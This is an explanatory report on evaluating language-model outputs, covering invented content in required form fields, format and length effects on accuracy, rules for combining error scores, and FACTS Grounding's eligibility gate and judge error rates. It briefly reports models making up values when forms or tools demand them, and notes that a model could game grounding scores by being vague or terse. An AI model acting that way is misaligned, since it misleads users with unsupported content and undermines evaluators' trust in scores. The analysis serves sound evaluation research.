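GPT-5.5's results are the clearest evidence that the form itself can make the difference. A program scored both kinds of form, so the jump from 0% to 100% doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Telling GPT-5.5 not to infer how people felt had no effect when the fields were required.

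The effect was much smaller for most of the open-weight models because they usually invented a reaction even in prose. They also rarely chose "insufficient evidence" when it was an option, so adding that option won't help every model.

Haiku's rate of invented content was 0% because it broke the required format instead. It refused to fill in the form with required fields in all 40 trials and explained why in prose, which a program expecting JSON can't read.

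The type of field also mattered. In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to describe a customer's phone call without a transcript. It invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials when it had to choose one from a fixed list, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write that none was available. With a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

Usman built these inputs so that the forms had no correct answer, so the results don't show how often models invent values in ordinary use. But Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found the same behavior in *Phare*, which tested 17 models on requests that required calling a software tool. When the user left out a value that the tool needed, models tended to make one up instead of not calling the tool.

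### Strict formats and wrong answers

Researchers disagree more about whether requiring a format makes answers worse when the model has everything it needs to answer. The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which reported that format restrictions made models worse at reasoning.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on maths, science, logic and writing in four formats, including JSON. In 144 comparisons on the reasoning tasks, covering the six open-weight models, the format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 and raised it in four. Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy when they were only asked to use the format.

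*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports that the effect of requiring JSON depends on how close a model is to its limit. On hard maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with it. Equally detailed instructions without JSON lowered Haiku's score by only 8 points. Much of Haiku's loss with JSON came from answers cut off by the length limit, but GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when it had enough room to finish.

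The Haiku result seems to conflict with that of Lee and colleagues, who found no loss when they asked the same model for JSON on maths problems. Fan required a long JSON answer with separate fields for the approach, each step and its verification, which may explain the difference. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

The loss can come from asking for a format or from enforcing it, which software can do by blocking any next piece of text that would break the format. Lee and colleagues found that most of the loss appeared as soon as they asked for the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite for three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. A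 developer therefore needs to test the particular model and schema.

In tests by Lee and colleagues and by Fan, models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered freely first and then converted the answer to the required format. This requires generating extra text, but it may be cheaper than using a stronger model.

These studies mostly measured wrong answers to problems, not content that a source didn't support, so they don't show that asking for JSON makes a model more likely to add a river to The Mill. But formats can change content even when no answer is wrong. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) repeated open requests such as "Name a tree" with a data format added, and the answers became less varied on average.

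### Length limits

Longer answers tend to contain a higher proportion of false claims. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. At 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words.

Early mistakes didn't seem to cause later ones. Putting a false detail in the first sentence of a biography barely changed the accuracy of the rest. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, so it was probably running out of facts it had learned well.

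The Mill's record contains much less information. Output A conveys all of it in eight words, so a model required to write at least 50 words would almost have to repeat itself or invent something.

Shorter length limits may also reduce unsupported content in summaries. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that hallucinations were concentrated near the end of long summaries. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026), the share of unfaithful summaries fell from 7.20% to 5.04% with a 50-word limit. But the tests with the limit left out one of the models, which could account for some of the improvement.

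The evidence that shorter answers invent less and omit more is therefore thin. These studies measured false or unsupported claims but not what the shorter texts left out. A direct test would give a model the same records with several word limits and count both additions and omissions.

Brevity can also make answers less accurate. Le Jeune and colleagues asked 17 models questions based on satire and misinformation, such as which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. Instructions to be brief made 11 of the models significantly worse at resisting the false information, by up to 20%. A model can accept a false premise just by naming a country, but it needs more words to explain that the story isn't true.

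## Combining the scores into one verdict

If one model omits more content and another invents more, a developer's choice between them depends on how the developer combines the error counts. Two reasonable rules for combining the same counts can lead to different choices.

### Four rules

A weighted sum gives each error a penalty and adds up the penalties, as MQM does. It works best when an editor will correct the outputs, because the total can then represent the amount of editing needed. Its weakness is that several small errors can add up to the same penalty as a large one. Under MQM's weights, five awkward phrases get the same total penalty as a wrong cuisine, although most diners would mind the wrong cuisine far more.

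A gate is a pass/fail test that an output must pass before its other scores count. It suits failures that make everything else irrelevant. For example, if a booking site can't parse an output, it doesn't matter whether the price inside is right. But an output that wrongly fails the gate loses all its other scores.

A stricter rule counts an output only if it passes every criterion, as benchmarks do when they score by prompt. This suits text that nobody checks before it reaches readers. However, the rule treats a missing article and an invented allergy warning as equally bad.

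An evaluator can also publish a profile, with one score per criterion, instead of combining the scores. A profile is most useful to developers who want to know what to fix and to readers with different needs. Most researchers already report scores this way. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of text generation papers reporting several metrics individually rose from 83.9% in 2022 to 88.0% in 2024, while the share comparing systems on several criteria jointly fell from 10.2% to 7.6%. But a profile shows which system is best overall only if one system is at least as good as the others on every criterion.

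The table applies the three combining rules to the restaurant example. It treats B's grammatical errors as minor and all content errors as major. The gate rejects anything that isn't a grammatical sentence of at most 12 words.

| Output | Weighted sum of penalties | Gate, then weighted sum | Passes every criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (clean) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| B ("moderately price") | 2 | Rejected | No |
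| C (no price) | 5 | 5 | No |
| D ("by the river") | 5 | 5 | No |
| E ("French") | 5 | 5 | No |
| F (river and families, 14 words) | 10 | Rejected | No |

B ranks second under the weighted sum but below C, D and E under the gate. The profile would list one output that is ungrammatical, one that is too long, one that omits a fact, one that gets a fact wrong and two that add something.

### FACTS Grounding: a gate in practice

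A model can avoid inventing anything by saying very little. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses a gate to stop models from scoring well this way. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version.

The benchmark has 860 public prompts and 859 private ones. Each prompt contains a document, a request such as a question or a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. They average 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and can be as long as 32,000. The researchers removed creative writing tasks and requests that needed expert knowledge, so a model rarely has a good reason to add anything that isn't in the document.

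Three model judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assess each response in two steps:

1. Does the response sufficiently address the request? If all three judges say no, it is ineligible and counts as inaccurate.
2. Does the prompt support every claim in the response? A single unsupported claim makes the response inaccurate. Greetings, opinions and other text that makes no factual claim don't need support.

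Each judge's score is the percentage of responses it counts as accurate after both steps, and the final score is the average of the judges' scores.

Because ineligible responses count as inaccurate, this gate has the same effect as requiring a response to pass both criteria. A gate gives a different result only if the scores that follow it are graded rather than pass/fail, or if the evaluator leaves rejected outputs out of the total.

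For The Mill, D, E and F would fail because each contains an unsupported claim. B would pass despite its bad grammar. C would probably pass because it still broadly addresses the request, even without the price. The gate is therefore a weak check on detailed instructions. For example, one prompt in the benchmark asks for exactly three bullet points in each section, but a response with four might well be eligible.

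The single-claim rule is much stricter, especially for long responses. Even if each claim independently has a 99% chance of being supported, a response with 40 claims has only a 67% chance of passing. A model can therefore raise its pass rate by keeping its answers short.

#### Why the gate exists

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports this, so the response would pass a check for grounding, but it doesn't give any reasons.

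#### How accurate the judges are

To choose a prompt for each judge, the researchers tested seven versions on 402 responses that people had labelled. They kept the version with the highest macro-F1, which gives accurate and inaccurate responses equal weight. This is a better measure than the share of correct verdicts, because a judge that approved everything would be right about roughly 87% of the test responses but have a macro-F1 below 50.

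| Judge | Macro-F1 | Inaccurate responses it approved | Accurate responses it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.5 | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7 | 32% | 17% |

The judges differ widely despite macro-F1 scores of about 70. If 80% of a model's responses were grounded, Gemini would approve 87% of all the responses at these error rates, and GPT-4o only 73%. The published scores differ in the same direction. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored Gemini 1.5 Flash's responses to the public prompts at 91.4%, while GPT-4o scored them at 82.0%. Using several judges also limits favoritism, since models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average.

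The judges were worse at deciding eligibility. On a separate set of 450 labelled responses, their macro-F1 scores were 60.9 for Claude, 56.3 for Gemini and 55.2 for GPT-4o. The error rates suggest that they missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible responses. The gate rejects a response only if all three judges call it ineligible, so it can catch at most as many as the judge that catches the fewest, which would be about 19% on that test set. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule to remove only the worst responses and keep the focus on grounding.

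#### How much the gate changed

These are the average scores of the five leading models before and after the gate.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 | 80.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 | −1.0 |

The other four models lost between 0.4 and 1.2 points. Jacovi and colleagues describe the overall reduction as 1% to 5%, which is somewhat more than these averages changed. The top two models swapped places and the rest kept theirs. The swap could easily be due to chance, because the two were less than a point apart both times and each score had a margin of error of nearly two points.

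The changes reflect only responses that were grounded but ineligible, since ungrounded responses had already failed. They are small either because few responses were evasive or because the judges missed most of the evasive ones. The gate may still be useful, because without it a developer could raise a model's score by training it to be vague.

#### Version 2 and the leaderboard

Version 2, from December 2025, keeps the same prompts and kind of gate but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. Cheng and colleagues report that each had a macro-F1 of about 65 on a new set of 320 labelled responses. That is lower than the original judges' 70, but the new set was evidently harder, since the original judges scored only 53 to 60 on it with the original prompt.

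Gemini 2.5 Pro led at launch with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9% and GPT-5 with 69.6%. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, keeps the private prompts and runs the leaderboard, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

By that score, the best model seems to have invented something or failed to answer in nearly a quarter of its responses, though much of the shortfall could come from judging errors. On the labelled set, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17% of the accurate responses and GPT-5 rejected 27%. If they made errors at the same rate on the leaderboard, a model that never invented anything would score about 78%. The judges may do better on responses from stronger models, but small differences near the top of the leaderboard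 are weak evidence that one model invents less than another.

Developers also run the benchmark with their own choice of judges. *Thomson* (2026) uses the 860 public prompts with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges, and counts a response as eligible if any one of them approves it. Its scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard's because the judges are different.

#### Averaging the benchmarks

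Google combines FACTS Grounding with three other benchmarks, which test answers about images, answers from memory and answers found through web search. The overall FACTS Score is the plain average of the four benchmark scores.

| Model | Grounding | Images | Memory | Search | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |

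Gemini 3 Pro had the highest FACTS Score at launch, but it scored five points lower than its predecessor on grounding. The older model would have been a better choice for summarising contracts, but only the separate category scores showed this.

### When the errors fall in the same outputs

Even a full profile can lead a reader to choose the wrong system. Suppose systems X and Y each write 100 restaurant descriptions, and raters check them for omissions, additions and grammatical errors. X makes 10 errors of each kind, all in different outputs, so 30 of its descriptions contain an error. Y makes 20 of each kind, but all in the same 20 outputs, so its other 80 descriptions have no errors.

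| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an omission | 10 | 20 |
| Outputs with an addition | 10 | 20 |
| Outputs with a grammatical error | 10 | 20 |
| Average pass rate | 90% | 80% |
| Clean outputs | 70 | 80 |

X is better on every criterion, but Y produces more outputs with nothing wrong.

In a weighted sum, Y's total penalty is twice X's whatever the weights, because Y makes twice as many errors of every kind. The choice between them depends on whether three errors in one description do as much harm as three errors in three descriptions. An editor who corrects every error would make 60 corrections for Y and 30 for X, but a publisher who throws out any faulty description could print 80 of Y's and 70 of X's.

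The separate error rates do put limits on the share of clean outputs. If the rates for *k* criteria are *e₁* to *eₖ*, then:

*max(0, 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ)) ≤ share of clean outputs ≤ 1 − largest error rate*

The share is lowest when no output has more than one kind of error, as with X. It is highest when the other kinds occur only in outputs that also have the most common kind, as with Y.

| | Lowest possible | If errors are unrelated | Highest possible | Actual |
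|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 70% | 72.9% | 90% | 70% |
| System Y | 40% | 51.2% | 80% | 80% |

The ranges overlap between 70% and 80%, so the error rates alone aren't enough to tell which system had more clean outputs. Someone who knew only those rates would probably guess X, but the other system had more.

The range of possible joint pass rates widens as evaluators add criteria. With ten criteria and a 5% error rate on each, anywhere from 50% to 95% of the outputs could be free of errors. Publishing the joint pass rate removes this uncertainty. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Multimodal, the two separate pass rates are consistent with any joint rate from 26.5% to 58.8%, and the published joint rate is 46.9%.

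### Scoring only the valid outputs

A gate can also mislead if the evaluator drops rejected outputs instead of counting them as failures. Suppose systems P and Q each receive 100 records and must return JSON.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 100 | 60 |
| Valid outputs with invented content | 20 | 6 |
| Invention rate among valid outputs | 20% | 10% |
| Usable outputs | 80 | 54 |

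If the evaluator scores only the valid outputs, Q appears to invent half as often as P. But P gives the developer 80 usable outputs and Q gives only 54. The two measures are related as follows:

*usable share = valid share × (1 − invention rate among valid outputs)*

To match P while keeping its 10% invention rate, Q would need about 89% of its outputs to be valid.

Q may not even be better at avoiding invention. If it fails to produce valid JSON on difficult records, its 60 valid outputs come from the easier ones, while P's rate covers all 100. P might have invented something in only 3 of those same 60 records and in 17 of the other 40. Its invention rate on the 60 records would then be 5%, compared with Q's 10%. A fairer comparison uses only the inputs on which both systems gave a valid output, and reports how many inputs that leaves out.

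Q is sometimes the better choice, because a program can detect invalid JSON and ask the model to try again. If every attempt has a 60% chance of being valid, regardless of the record, Q needs about 1.7 attempts per record and ends up with 90 usable outputs. But if the same 40 records fail every time, retrying doesn't help.

Readers also see fewer inventions from Q. Suppose a usable output is worth 1, an invalid output 0, and an output with invented content does harm *c*. P is then worth 80 − 20*c* and Q is worth 54 − 6*c*. Q is better if *c* is more than about 1.9, so the choice depends on whether an output with invented content does about twice as much harm as a usable output does good.

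FACTS Parametric, the benchmark for answers from memory, lets a model decline to answer a question. Cheng and colleagues report the model's accuracy both on the questions it attempted and on all questions.

| | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 67.6% | 5.1% |
| Correct, of questions attempted | 49.6% | 32.3% |
| Correct, of all questions | 16.0% | 30.6% |

GPT-5 mini looks much better on the questions it attempted, but Gemini 2.5 Flash answered nearly twice as many correctly overall. Gemini also answered roughly 64% of all questions incorrectly, compared with about 16% for GPT-5 mini. If a wrong answer does at least a third as much harm as a right answer does good, GPT-5 mini is the better model.

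The benchmark also reports an F1 score that combines the two kinds of accuracy. GPT-5 mini scores 24.2 and Gemini 31.4, but like any single score, F1 depends on a judgment about how bad wrong answers are.

### Ranking systems without fixed weights

People who disagree about how to weight the criteria can still agree that one system is better if it comes out ahead under every reasonable way of combining them. Garces Arias and colleagues apply this idea to generated text with a method called generalized stochastic dominance.

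The method first separates cardinal scores, where the size of a difference is meaningful, from ordinal scores, where only the order is. Many automatic metrics are cardinal, while human ratings are ordinal. A rating of 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. Using a weighted sum of human ratings means treating those steps as equal.

The method then considers every function *u* that turns a text's scores into a single number and meets two conditions:

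- If one text is at least as good as another on every criterion, its number can't be lower.
- A larger improvement on the cardinal criteria must be worth at least as much as a smaller one, provided that the improvement on the ordinal criteria is also at least as large.

For the ordinal criteria, the method counts one improvement as at least as large as another only if it starts no higher and ends no lower on the scale. Going from 2 to 5 is therefore at least as large an improvement as going from 3 to 4, but the method cannot compare going from 1 to 2 with going from 4 to 5.

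System S dominates system T if:

*average of u over S's texts ≥ average of u over T's texts, for every such u*

The result is the front, which is the set of systems that no other system strictly dominates. The researchers also provide a statistical test of whether a system belongs there, since results from a sample of prompts might be misleading.

#### A test on human writing

The researchers tested the method on 50 prompts from Wikipedia and Wikinews articles. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, continued each prompt five times, using a different procedure for choosing the next word each time. The original human continuation brought the total to six texts per prompt. Two of the researchers rated all 300 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from, and an automatic metric called Q\*Text supplied a cardinal score.

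Human writing belonged in the front, with a significant result in all five comparisons. This means that none of the five procedures dominated it, but human writing was not necessarily the best. The result was also fragile, because it stayed significant only if at most one of the 50 prompts came from a different population than the rest.

#### What the method can't decide

The method doesn't rank systems within the front, so it generally doesn't identify a single best one. For example, if the evaluator treats yes/no results as ordinal, the allowed functions include both the average pass rate, on which X scores higher, and the share of clean outputs, on which Y scores higher. Neither system dominates the other, so both stay in the front.

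If the evaluator treats the same yes/no results as cardinal, removing an omission must be worth the same whether or not the output has other errors. Only weighted sums meet this condition, and X ranks first under all of them, so X dominates. The evaluator hasn't had to choose weights, but the ranking depends on the decision to treat the results as cardinal.

Someone also has to choose the criteria. Adding one can bring a system into the front just because it does well on that criterion, so a long list may leave nearly every system there. A single criterion can also still contain fixed weights. For example, Q\*Text combines measures of coherence, diversity and predictability by a set formula, and the result counts as one score.

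The method is most useful for ruling systems out. If a developer is comparing ten models and six are dominated, the developer can drop those six without setting any weights. To choose among the other four, the developer has to decide which errors matter most.

### What to publish

Readers can apply their own rule only if they know which errors occurred together. A small table is enough to show this for a few yes/no criteria. This one covers X and Y.

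| Omission | Addition | Grammatical error | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 70 | 80 |
| Yes | No | No | 10 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 10 | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 20 |
| Any other combination | | | 0 | 0 |

A reader can use these counts to work out each error rate, the share of clean outputs, any weighted sum and the effect of using any criterion as a gate. The number of possible combinations grows from 8 for three criteria to 1,024 for ten, so a file with one row per output is easier to publish for longer lists.

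Each row should give the result for every criterion and identify the input, so that readers can compare systems on the same inputs. If an output can contain several errors of one kind, yes/no results aren't enough to compute a weighted sum, so the file should also give the number of errors and the severity of each.

Invalid outputs and refusals should stay in the file. If raters can't check an invalid output for invented content, the entry should be "not assessed" instead of "no", because a blank JSON output would otherwise count as free of inventions. Readers also need the scores from before the gate if an evaluator uses one. Jacovi and colleagues published theirs. Benchmarks with private prompts can release the labels without the text.

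Readers also need each judge's error rates, given separately for good outputs it rejected and bad outputs it approved. A flawless model might score only about 78% on FACTS Grounding, and a single accuracy figure or macro-F1 wouldn't have shown this.

An evaluator who wants to announce a winner should choose the rule before seeing the results. Anyone who chose it afterwards could make either X or Y win.
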